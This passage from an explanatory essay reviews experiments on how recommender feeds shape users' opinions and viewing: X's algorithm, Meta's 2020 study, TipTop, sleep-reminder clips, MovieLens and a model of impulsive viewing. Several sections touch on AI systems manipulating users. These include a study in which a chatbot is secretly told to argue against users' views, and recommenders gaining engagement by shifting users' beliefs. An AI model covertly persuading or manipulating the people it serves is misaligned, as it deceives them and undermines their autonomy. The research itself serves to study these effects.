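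If Knight is right, preventing change does harm, and a safe-shift penalty could make that harm worse. Judged by her initial preferences, the listener in the example permanently loses 0.3 on every song in the new style. The natural baseline may not help either. If the catalogue holds 100 styles in equal numbers, a random feed would have to play about 1,000 songs before she had heard ten in this one. Until then, the new style could score at most (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5 under the penalty, less than the familiar style's 0.6, so the recommender would have no reason to introduce it. If the random feed had run long enough for her to acquire the taste, the new style would score 0.7, and the penalty would no longer prevent the recommender from introducing it. The 2022 paper uses the random feed to represent leaving people alone, but in this case the feed itself would change what she likes.

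Knight recommends that platforms judge their recommendations over longer periods, track how past menus have affected familiarity, and explore more than any single test would justify. Longer periods bring back the risk of user tampering, because the system can then gain engagement from a reader gradually becoming more partisan as well as from a listener gradually coming to like jazz, and the two gains may look the same. Extra exploration carries less of that risk, because unfamiliar music added to a feed at random isn't chosen for its effect on the listener.

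## The X experiment: opinions moved when the algorithm was switched on

The models and simulations so far assume that a feed can change the people who use it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this on real users in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 Americans to one of X's two feeds for about seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than users who stayed on the chronological feed. Users who switched the other way did not become more liberal.

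### Two comparisons

At the time, X had a "Following" tab, which showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The default tab, "For you", reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. Anyone could choose either tab, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. Through the polling firm YouGov, they recruited people who said they used X at least several times a month, and paid them $2.50 to keep to one feed and return for a second survey.

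Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Each person then had an even chance of being assigned either feed. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithm and 626 stayed. Among those who began on the algorithm, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. The finding that opinions moved when the algorithm was switched on therefore comes from 1,206 people, about a quarter of the sample.

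About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Data from a browser extension that some of them installed showed 89% using the assigned feed. The researchers compared people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it. This keeps the groups comparable and, if anything, understates the effect of using the feed.

The paper reports dropout of 21.8%, although its counts of 6,043 completed first surveys and 4,965 second ones imply 17.8%. Dropout was almost the same for both feeds, but slightly higher among people who had to change feeds than among those who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%). To check how much dropout could have distorted the results, Gauthier and colleagues assumed that the missing people held extreme views in one direction or the other. They concluded that dropout made little difference.

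### Opinions after seven weeks

The table gives the averages for the four groups, with differences in percentage points.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Difference | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | 43.3% | 44.3% | +0.9 |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | 23.4% | 22.4% | −1.0 |
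| Negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | 41.0% | 40.2% | −0.8 |
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | 80.5% | 78.9% | −1.6 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | 9.8% | 10.0% | +0.2 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures, and the last row covers only people who shared their X handles.)

All five estimated effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none is precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points for views of Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, and from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime. To avoid relying on any one question, the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04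 to 0.21). That would move someone with median views to about the 55th percentile.

In *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, says that such effects are small by the usual conventions, but that they appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years. The effect may level off fairly soon, though, judging by the table. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held much the same views as people who had been using it all along. If opinions kept moving at the same pace, the long-term users should be well to their right. This is only tentative evidence, because the two groups differ in other ways.

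Switching the algorithm on or off had practically no effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel toward their own party than toward the other). It also didn't significantly affect their wellbeing. The change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample is too small to compare these groups reliably.

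For people who switched the algorithm off, the overall index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, if anything in a conservative direction. The published P value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off undid the effect of switching on, the index should have moved by about −0.12, far outside that interval. The "off" comparison also has three times as many people as the "on" comparison, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result. The two effects should cancel out if one undoes the other, but they add up to 0.14. By the same rough arithmetic, that is about 2.9 standard errors from zero, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be chance.

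### How a chronological feed can keep the effect

The browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The algorithmic feed still had nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, which is less surprising given that the sample had about twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The algorithm changed the sources of posts more than their politics, with news organisations falling from 26.7% of posts to 11.3% and political activists rising from 21.5% to 27.3%.

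People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but the number of liberal accounts they followed did not rise significantly. Gauthier and colleagues propose that this is why switching the algorithm off has so little effect. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts that post equally often, 10 of them run by conservative activists. While the algorithm is on, she finds and follows 10 more. If she goes back to her chronological feed, conservative activists will write about 18% of the posts in it, up from 10%, until she unfollows somebody.

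Let L be the list of accounts she follows at first, and L′ the longer list she follows after using the algorithm. Let C(L) and A(L) be the chronological and algorithmic feeds she sees when she follows L. Switching the algorithm on replaces C(L) with A(L), and over the following weeks L becomes L′. Switching it off then replaces A(L′) with C(L′), so she does not return to C(L).

The researchers could check part of this because the extension captured the chronological feed even for people who were using the algorithm. Among people who had switched to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher than among people who had stayed chronological, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. The estimate is imprecise (2.6 to 15.5) because only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and probably about a quarter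 of them had started on the chronological feed. Still, it is good evidence that using the algorithm changes the chronological feed a user would go back to.

An effect can last in this way without any lasting change in the user. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the newsreader's opinion drifts back toward its starting point once the site stops favouring one side. A user's opinion on X might also drift back if her feed returned to what it was, but the accounts she follows keep the feed slanted.

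### The Facebook and Instagram experiment

In an earlier and better-known experiment, academics working with Meta gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the change cut their use by about a fifth, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced exposure to uncivil posts by 43% but increased exposure to posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%. Yet the researchers detected no effect on affective polarisation, polarisation over issues or political knowledge.

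The researchers in Meta's 2020 US election study had expected a chronological feed to reduce polarisation. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists some of the reasons they offered for the null result. Three months may have been too short, and participants' friends were still using the algorithm, which could have influenced what those friends posted. The study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the work rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence.

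The two experiments are easy to reconcile. Meta's participants were already using the algorithm, many of them presumably for years, so the researchers tested only the effect of switching it off. The X experiment also found that switching it off had no effect on opinions. Opinions moved only when the algorithm was switched on, which the Meta researchers didn't test. Neither experiment found an effect on affective polarisation.

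This doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had influenced its users' politics. Switching off a feed would produce a null result whether it had never affected anyone or its effects had persisted. Facebook's feed may not have favoured one side as X's did in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi regards the two results as complementary and attributes the difference to how the platforms work.

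Other experiments give some indirect support to the idea about followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who quit Facebook for a study in 2018 became less polarised. Quitting removes both the algorithm and the accounts a person follows, but it also removes everything else on Facebook.

Long-term users also respond, at least a little, when researchers reorder their posts. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith describes a study in which changing people's exposure to hostile political posts on X altered their feelings toward the other party within days. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the feeds of users on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, for instance by promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties. Across 9,386 participants, affective polarisation fell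 by about 0.03 standard deviations. These interventions could push down or replace posts from accounts that people already followed, whereas a chronological feed leaves those posts in. But the effect is very small, and it concerns feelings about parties, which didn't change in the X experiment.

### What the asymmetry leaves open

Nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people whose opinions moved were still assigned to the algorithm when they answered the final survey, so their answers can't show whether the change would have lasted after they switched it off. The people who did switch it off had already used it for an unknown time, and nobody had recorded their opinions or the accounts they followed before they started using it. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) nevertheless describes the effects as "shown to persist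 even after users return to a chronological feed". The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) presents the followed accounts as the explanation for the asymmetry, while the paper claims only that they help to explain it.

The two comparisons also involve different kinds of people. Users on the chronological feed in 2023 had chosen it over the default. They were older than the rest, more often white, more likely to have been to college (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news. They also used X slightly more often. That is a little odd, because YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, a poll about social media in general, found that the heaviest users leaned toward algorithmic feeds, while Americans overall preferred chronological ones by 46% to 26%.

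Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on these characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that reweighting can't rule out differences they didn't measure. Someone who wants control over what she reads might choose the chronological feed and also react more strongly to losing that feed. In that case, switching the algorithm on might have affected the other three quarters of users much less.

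Opinions may also persist without the followed accounts. A user who comes to believe that the Trump investigations were improper may remember the argument, and might still hold that view seven weeks later even if X had removed every account from her following list.

A longer experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would move chronological users onto the algorithm for seven weeks and then return them to the chronological feed. Half would keep the accounts they had started following, and the other half would have their old follow list restored. If followed accounts sustain the effect, opinions should revert only in the half with the restored list. If opinions persist on their own, they should revert in neither half. If the asymmetry arose because chronological users react more strongly to any feed, opinions should revert in both.

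This experiment would be harder to run on X today. NDTV reports that Grok, X's AI, now ranks the Following tab by default, although users can still switch it to chronological order. A user who leaves "For you" may therefore still see posts ranked by an algorithm.

Experiments like these also can't show what would happen if everybody switched at once. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated this in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, using a model fitted to political and news accounts on Italian Twitter. In the simulation, giving all users a chronological feed spread their attention over more accounts and increased the overlap between different accounts' audiences. The model doesn't include opinions, so it can't show whether anyone's would have changed.

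### Opinions are not tastes

If these results hold up, they show that a real recommender can steer its users by changing their beliefs, perhaps without anyone at X intending it. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. Quattrociocchi thinks the shift in opinion could be a by-product of ranking posts by engagement when conservative posts happened to be more engaging.

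The results don't show a preference shift in the strict sense. A user's opinion of Zelensky depends heavily on what she has heard about him, and the algorithm changed what she heard. The change in policy priorities is more ambiguous. A user might rank immigration higher because she now cares more about it, or because the posts she saw convinced her it is a bigger problem than she had thought. The survey recorded her ranking, which would be the same either way.

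The new accounts people followed are no better as evidence that their tastes changed. Someone who follows a conservative activist may have come to like that kind of post, or she may have found an account she would always have enjoyed. The second reading fits the finding that opinions moved mainly among Republicans and Independents, who were already more receptive to such content. The researchers didn't compare people's reactions to the same posts before and after the algorithm was switched on. Experiments on short-video feeds that looked at taste more directly found that it held steady.

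The researchers didn't measure regret. They asked about life satisfaction, which didn't change significantly, but a person can be satisfied with her life and still wish she had spent her evenings differently. People on the algorithm were less likely to cut back on X, but that doesn't rule out regret either. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that people reply to posts they dislike, so engagement can rise without enjoyment. Northwestern University (2026) reports that in an experiment on the social network Bluesky, users enjoyed the platform more after the election with a diversified feed that showed less toxic content than with one built around engagement.

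The users who switched the algorithm on probably did lose something by their initial preferences, since they had chosen the chronological feed when both were free. The experiment ended with the second survey, before they chose which tab to open without being paid to stay on the algorithm. That choice might have revealed their later preferences. If most had gone straight back to the chronological feed, that would suggest they had disliked the change, and if most had stayed, that they had come to like the algorithm or had merely got used to it.

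## Two short-video experiments: steady tastes and a learning algorithm

On X, part of the algorithm's effect probably lasted because users had followed new accounts. But users of short-video apps mostly watch whatever the algorithm picks, so a platform can replace nearly everything they see at once. Two experiments on such apps help to distinguish changing users' tastes from discovering them. When a platform in India stopped personalising users' feeds, they went on sharing the hateful posts they saw at least as readily. When a platform in China promoted videos telling people to go to bed, users stayed up later, perhaps because the recommender had learned something new about what they liked.

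### A random feed in India

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian platform that she calls TipTop, which resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users a month. They use it largely to find things to forward on WhatsApp, such as religious posts and good-morning greetings. From February 2023 until the end of the year, TipTop stopped personalising the feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users. Another 6 million users served as a control group. Users didn't know they were in the experiment, because TipTop's terms of service already allowed such tests.

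TipTop's algorithm describes each user's tastes with a list of numbers and ranks posts by how well they match those tastes. For treated users, the experiment replaced these numbers every day with random ones close to the control group's average, so what a user had previously liked no longer affected what she saw.

Kalra's main results cover only the first month and come from 231,814 Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. She focused on "toxic" posts, meaning those that scored above 0.2 on Perspective, a Google tool that rates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to drive people out of a discussion. Most of the toxic political posts on TipTop attack Muslims.

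| Average per user in the first month | Personalised feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Toxic shares per toxic post viewed | 0.040 | 0.047 | +18% |

(The last row averages each user's own rate, so it doesn't equal the ratio of the rows above.)

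Time on the app fell by 35%, from almost seven hours a month to about four and a half. The number of posts viewed fell by only 14%, so people also spent about a quarter less time on each post.

In the online abstract of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra attributes the 27% fall mainly to lower use by people with more interest in toxic posts. But on average, treated users viewed 14% fewer posts, and the toxic share of what they viewed also fell by about 14%, which suggests a more even split between lower use and the changed feed. Among the fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic, toxic views fell by 49% and total views by 23%, so the change in the feed mattered more than the drop in use, although these users cut back the most. The fifth with the least toxic feeds didn't cut back, even though they now saw about 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10.

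### Did anyone's taste change?

Once the feed stopped catering to their taste for toxic posts, treated users shared a higher proportion of the toxic posts they still saw, and the increase was largest among those with the most toxic feeds. If the personalised feed had been keeping up that taste, one might expect it to have weakened and users to have responded less to each toxic post. Treated users also became choosier overall, sharing 5.7% of all the posts they viewed, compared with 7.5% in the control group.

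Kalra describes this as users seeking out what they like. They did search more, but searches led to only 0.01% of posts viewed and 0.004% of posts shared, so searching can't explain much. A simpler explanation is that someone who likes to send her family a couple of such posts a week will share a larger fraction of them when she sees fewer. Either way, users' tastes seem to have held steady for a month.

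The users with the least toxic feeds saw about 30% more toxic posts than before but did not share more of them. This is only weak evidence that exposure doesn't create a taste for such posts, because the increase amounted to three posts a month.

The experiment can't show where these tastes came from. The average account dated from 2022, so the algorithm had months to influence users before the experiment, as it had with the long-term users in Gauthier and colleagues' X experiment.

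Kalra also surveyed 8,387 treated and control users, in three waves between May 2023 and July 2024. Treated users who had seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other platforms, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.06). Political attitudes did not differ between the groups, and the survey could rule out a gap of 5 percentage points. Several of the effects on X were about that size, so a similar effect would have been near the limit of what this survey could detect. If the heaviest viewers of toxic posts found them on other apps, their overall exposure may not have fallen much, in which case we would not expect their attitudes to change.

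### A model with fixed tastes

To estimate how strongly a feed influences what people share, Kalra built a model in which each user has a fixed taste for toxic posts but also takes her feed as a guide to what people like her consider acceptable. With her estimate, the toxic share of what a user passes on is

(toxic share of her feed)^0.16 × (her own taste)^0.84

Suppose a user's taste is 8%, meaning that 8% of what she shares would be toxic if her feed matched her taste. If the platform cuts the toxic share of her feed from 8% to 2%, the toxic share of what she passes on falls only to 6.4%. The estimate of 0.16 is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 0.04 to 0.27), but even the upper end implies limited influence.

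The model assumes that tastes are fixed, so it can't be evidence that they are. But the 0.16 should include any effect of a month's exposure on what people choose to share, whether through perceived norms or through taste. So if the rest of the model is right, any change in taste over that month was small. The model also assumes that TipTop's algorithm had matched each feed exactly to its user's taste before the experiment. If the algorithm misjudged some users, Kalra's measure of their tastes would partly reflect those mistakes.

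She used the model to simulate policies that TipTop would not try for fear of looking partisan by singling out particular users or posts. One policy mixed random posts into the personalised feeds of users with a strong taste for toxic posts. When 60% of the feed was random, these users shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because a smaller proportion of what they shared was toxic, and they used TipTop only slightly less. When 80% or more was random, the reduction was larger but came mostly from their using TipTop less. Some of the toxic sharing might move to other platforms, which the model leaves out.

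### The sleep reminders

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms recruited 28 actors, singers and other celebrities to record friendly clips, generally under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed what happened when the platform promoted the clips in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

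From 29 April to 6 May, the platform added a small bonus to the ranking score of these clips for a random 10% of its users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the rest. About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, as did 2.3% of the control group, who could still come across one without the bonus.

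Treated users stayed up later, spending 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group and 2.18% more time overall. The increase in late-night use shrank to about 7% in the week after the campaign but was still 3.6% eight weeks after it. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, then the difference was no longer statistically significant.

These effects are surprisingly large for a change to at most one video, when a typical user gets about 400 a day. If the whole increase came from the 16% of users who saw a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by 93% of the control average. That figure exaggerates the relative change, because the average includes the third of users who never opened the app at night during the experiment, and people who received reminders were presumably already heavier night users. The reminders may also have worked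 as intended on a few people. Among users who had not been on the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but this could easily be chance.

### Demand the system had missed

Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and related content. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a category seldom shows it to her, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. The bonus made the recommender show her the category anyway, and her response then changed her feed. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration".

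In their model, the system has an estimate m of a user's interest in a category, while her actual interest is v. After a period of use, its new estimate is on average

(1 − ω)m + ωv

where ω is the weight it gives to the new data. Because updating a feed is costly, the system leaves it alone unless the estimate has moved by more than some threshold.

Suppose her actual interest is 0.6, the system's estimate is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary use provides little information, so ω is only 0.1 and the estimate rises to 0.24, too little to change the feed. The campaign produces more informative data and raises ω to 0.5. The estimate then rises to 0.4, which is enough to change the feed. The model measures the quality of the match as 1 minus the squared gap between her interest and the feed. The match therefore improves from 0.84 to 0.96, and she watches more even though her interest has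 stayed at 0.6.

On this account, the recommender found a taste she already had. The new feed might then strengthen that taste, but the extra viewing can be explained without assuming that it did.

### Ruling out other explanations

Luo and colleagues argue that if the clips had worked by persuading people that late-night viewing was fun, or simply by being a novelty, the effects should have faded quickly and left the rest of the feed unchanged. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommended videos about games was 3.9% higher for treated users than for the control group, and the share about anime was 2.5% higher. The shares about books and cars were 2.4% and 1.8% lower. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign generally gained the most.

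The clips might also have worked as advertisements for celebrity content. If so, people should have become especially likely to play celebrity-related videos when the feed offered them. They did play a larger proportion of the videos they were offered, but this happened in almost every category, and the increase wasn't significantly related to how closely a category was linked to celebrities (p = 0.23). Luo and colleagues think the recommender got better at choosing videos within each category. The clips could also have made people fonder of the whole platform, which would produce much the same pattern. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted feed doesn't control, didn't change. This is evidence against that explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't completely rule it out.

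Their own account has weak points too. After the campaign, celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% in relative terms, from 2.03% of the feed to about 2.04%. If the system had detected a hidden demand for celebrities, we would expect a bigger change there than in games. The model also predicts the largest effects for users who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system's estimates of their interest are least certain. The measured effects roughly follow that pattern, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant.

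The time of night might explain some of the changes in the feed. The platform's ranking takes the hour into account, so someone who starts watching at 2 a.m. might get more games and anime because the system offers more of them then. A few late nights could also have become a habit, which would fit with late-night use staying higher after the effect on total use had faded. Luo and colleagues object that habit would repeat old viewing patterns and not change the mix of content, but a habit of watching at a different hour could repeat old patterns and still change the mix.

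A further experiment could settle this by showing the reminders again and keeping the responses of half the treated users out of the recommender's training data. If the recommender's learning causes the extra viewing, that viewing should persist only among the users whose responses it can learn from. If the extra viewing persists equally in both halves, the clips must have changed something in the users.

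### Was the extra viewing good for them?

A better-matched feed can leave a user worse off if it keeps them watching at 2 a.m. instead of sleeping. The platform presumably thought this was true of many users, since it presented the campaign as a way to reduce unhealthy late-night use. But some people who stayed up may have enjoyed the videos and not minded being tired. Luo and colleagues measured only what people did on the app, and they leave open whether users were better or worse off.

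Kalra takes the 35% drop in time on TipTop as a sign that users value personalisation. The drop shows that a personalised feed holds people's attention better, but they might stay because they value it or merely because they find it harder to put down. In her trial registration, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (2023), Kalra planned to measure users' wellbeing and how much they would pay for a personalised feed. Those measures could help to distinguish these explanations, but her 2025 paper doesn't report them and leaves mental health and digital addiction to later work.

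### Recommendations as information

A recommendation can also change what someone chooses by giving her information. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested this on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films the site would be most likely to recommend and randomly divided them into three groups. For six months, the site recommended films from only one group. The researchers asked users how good they expected films from that group and a second group to be, which drew users' attention to the second group without recommending it. They neither recommended films from the third group nor asked about them.

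Users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group. Being asked about a film raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and a recommendation raised it by 1.8 points. Some of the difference might come from users seeing recommended films more often, but recommendations also changed users' beliefs about films. When a user was unsure about a film, a recommendation made her more certain and moved her expectations closer to the site's prediction. Recommendations also made users 4.5 points more likely to open a film's details page, but asking about a film had no such effect.

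A recommendation can therefore have a large effect even if the user's taste doesn't change. This probably matters less on a short-video app, where videos play automatically and the user can judge them within seconds.

### Why a chatbot differs from a feed

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform and tested with 3,160 people whether a chatbot could secretly change its users' minds. Such a chatbot might seem more dangerous than a feed, because it can tailor its arguments to each person. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It did so for eight weeks, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The researchers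 chose basic income because few people feel strongly about it and it appeals across party lines, which should make opinions easier to change.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point. A single conversation with the chatbot arguing openly moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a backlash.

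That conclusion doesn't carry over to feeds. A chatbot's user largely decides what to talk about, so to avoid suspicion the chatbot has to wait for her to bring up a subject like the economy. A feed chooses every item and can return to a subject many times a day. It also has no need to hide arguments, because other people make them openly in their posts. The user can see that an activist is trying to persuade her, but not why the feed chose that activist's post over thousands of others. Measured in standard deviations, X's algorithm moved political opinions over three times as far as the covert chatbot did, although the two experiments covered different issues and different people.

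## Impulsive viewing: regret without a change in taste

The TipTop experiment left open whether people stay on a personalised feed because they value it or because they find it hard to stop. In the second case, a user can regret her viewing even if no recommender has changed her tastes. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a user and compares her to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before noticing. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it, although the guest may hope he will put it somewhere else.

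### Two systems in one session

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers. System 2 is reflective, looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app at all. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. The researchers call p the "moreishness" of the content, from "moreish", a British word for food that makes people want more.

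After each item, system 2 also has a probability q of still wanting another. Items are worth v to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing for the rest of that session. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere.

The length of a session follows from the order of these events. System 2 always wants the first item, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of wanted items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). After that, only system 1 keeps her watching. The last item she wanted may itself fail to appeal to system 1, in which case she leaves at once. The expected number of unwanted items is therefore p + p² + … = p/(1 − p), and not 1/(1 − p), as it would be if she always had to sit through at least one. Adding the two parts gives

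session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Each wanted item gains her v − W and each unwanted one costs her W. If W = 1,

net value = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

If the value of the whole session is negative at the start, system 2 doesn't open the app. If it is positive, the user has no reason to leave early to avoid the unwanted part, because as long as she still wants more, the rest of the session is worth as much to her as the whole session was at the start.

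Suppose v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, so that she wants five items per session on average and would gain 2.5 from them if she could stop on time.

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Unwanted items | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 8, if she came | 3 | −0.5, so she stays away |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 makes her sessions over a fifth longer and removes almost all of their value to her. If a platform kept raising p, her sessions would lengthen steadily until she abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same happens whenever p is the only thing a platform can change, and that the value of p that maximises session length leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

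### How a well-meaning platform goes wrong

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make users happy but can see only how long they stay, and that it takes a longer session as a sign of a happier user. That inference would be reasonable if system 1 played no part and items were all worth about the same.

Suppose the platform tests two changes to the feed in the second row of the table. One raises p to 0.7. The other finds content that holds her real interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to about 0.84. Both lengthen sessions from 6 items to 7.3, but the first cuts her net value to 0.17, while the second raises it to about 2.2. More detailed data on session lengths wouldn't necessarily help, because swapping p and q in the formulas leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. If items are worth 4, a feed with q at 0.8 and p at 0.5 gives her a net value of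 14, and one with q at 0.5 and p at 0.8 gives her 2, although sessions average 6 items in both. A charity that wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank her feed by past engagement would have the same difficulty telling such feeds apart.

Whether more engagement is good for her depends on what content the platform has to choose from. Each possible feed has its own p, q and v, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the "content manifold". When the platform adjusts features it can observe, such as topic or length, it moves to a different combination without knowing which one. If the available content differs only in quality, so that q and v rise together, maximising engagement also maximises her net value. If it differs only in moreishness, the two goals conflict from the start.

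The features that tempt people often make content better too. Suppose that v rises from 1.5 toward 2.5 as p rises from 0 toward 1, with q still at 0.8. Her net value then climbs from 2.5 to about 4.0 at p = 0.55, where sessions average 6.2 items, and falls to zero at p = 0.87, where they average 11.9. A platform that began with dull content would be right to pursue engagement for a while, but it could not tell from its data on session length when to stop.

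Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, the former must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer while being worth less per item. The second case can occur without impulsiveness, as when a long series of instructional videos keeps someone watching because it takes so long to reach the answer. With p at zero, ten videos worth 1.2 each give her a net value of 2.0, less than the 2.5 she gets from five videos worth 1.5 each.

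They also prove that engagement is a good guide if nothing available is very moreish and everything is worth about the same. For example, if no feed has p above 0.05, every feed's v is within 0.02 of 1.5, and a session on the best feed averages five items, the most engaging feed leaves her at most 0.28 per session worse off than the best feed would. This offers little reassurance about a large platform, whose catalogue is unlikely to be so uniform.

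### What else a platform could measure

A platform can ask users whether a session was worth their time, but the answers are easy to misread. In the example with p at 0.7, the average net value is −0.2 for sessions of 7 items and +1.7 for sessions of 20, because a very long session usually means that system 2 was enjoying the feed. A platform that surveyed users of only this feed could conclude that long sessions are good for them, even though it had lengthened the average session by making the feed more moreish. It is safer to compare satisfaction across versions of the feed. If the versions that increase engagement also lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement.

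As p rises, people whose time is worth more elsewhere stop visiting first. At p = 0.75, the user in the table stays away, but someone whose time is worth 0.8 per item still gains about 1.1 per session. Longer sessions among fewer visitors therefore suggest that the feed has become more like junk food.

Autoplay raises p because it gives system 2 fewer chances to intervene. If a platform introduces autoplay and viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. A link from a friend also bypasses system 2, by starting a session that the user might never have chosen to start.

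A reminder to take a break works like an item that has no value and doesn't tempt anyone. Suppose one item in ten is a break that takes as long as a video and doesn't reduce her wish for more. In the feed with p at 0.7, these breaks raise her net value from 0.17 to 0.24. In a feed with p at 0.2, they lower her net value from 2.25 to 1.72, because they mostly interrupt viewing she wanted.

Offering more choice can also leave the user worse off. If each thumbnail on a menu has a 10% chance of tempting system 1, at least one will do so 27% of the time on a menu of three and 65% of the time on a menu of ten. A platform that picks the menu size with the highest engagement will therefore tend to offer more options than is best for the user. But Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case in which a larger menu makes the user choosier about staying, so that she watches less and gets more out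 of it.

### Regret in every session

The user in the third row of the table watches 2.3 items per session that she doesn't want, and loses 2.3 units compared with stopping when she has had enough. Her average loss doesn't shrink however long she uses the app, so her regret is persistent by a reflective standard that counts only system 2's preferences. Her tastes never change, and she isn't mistaken about anything. She foresees the unwanted viewing and opens the app anyway, because the session as a whole is still worth slightly more than her time elsewhere.

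Compared with never opening the app, she has no regret. Whether she regrets the session therefore depends on whether she could have stopped on time. She may have had that option if she can set a timer that works. Otherwise, only the platform could have given her the better session.

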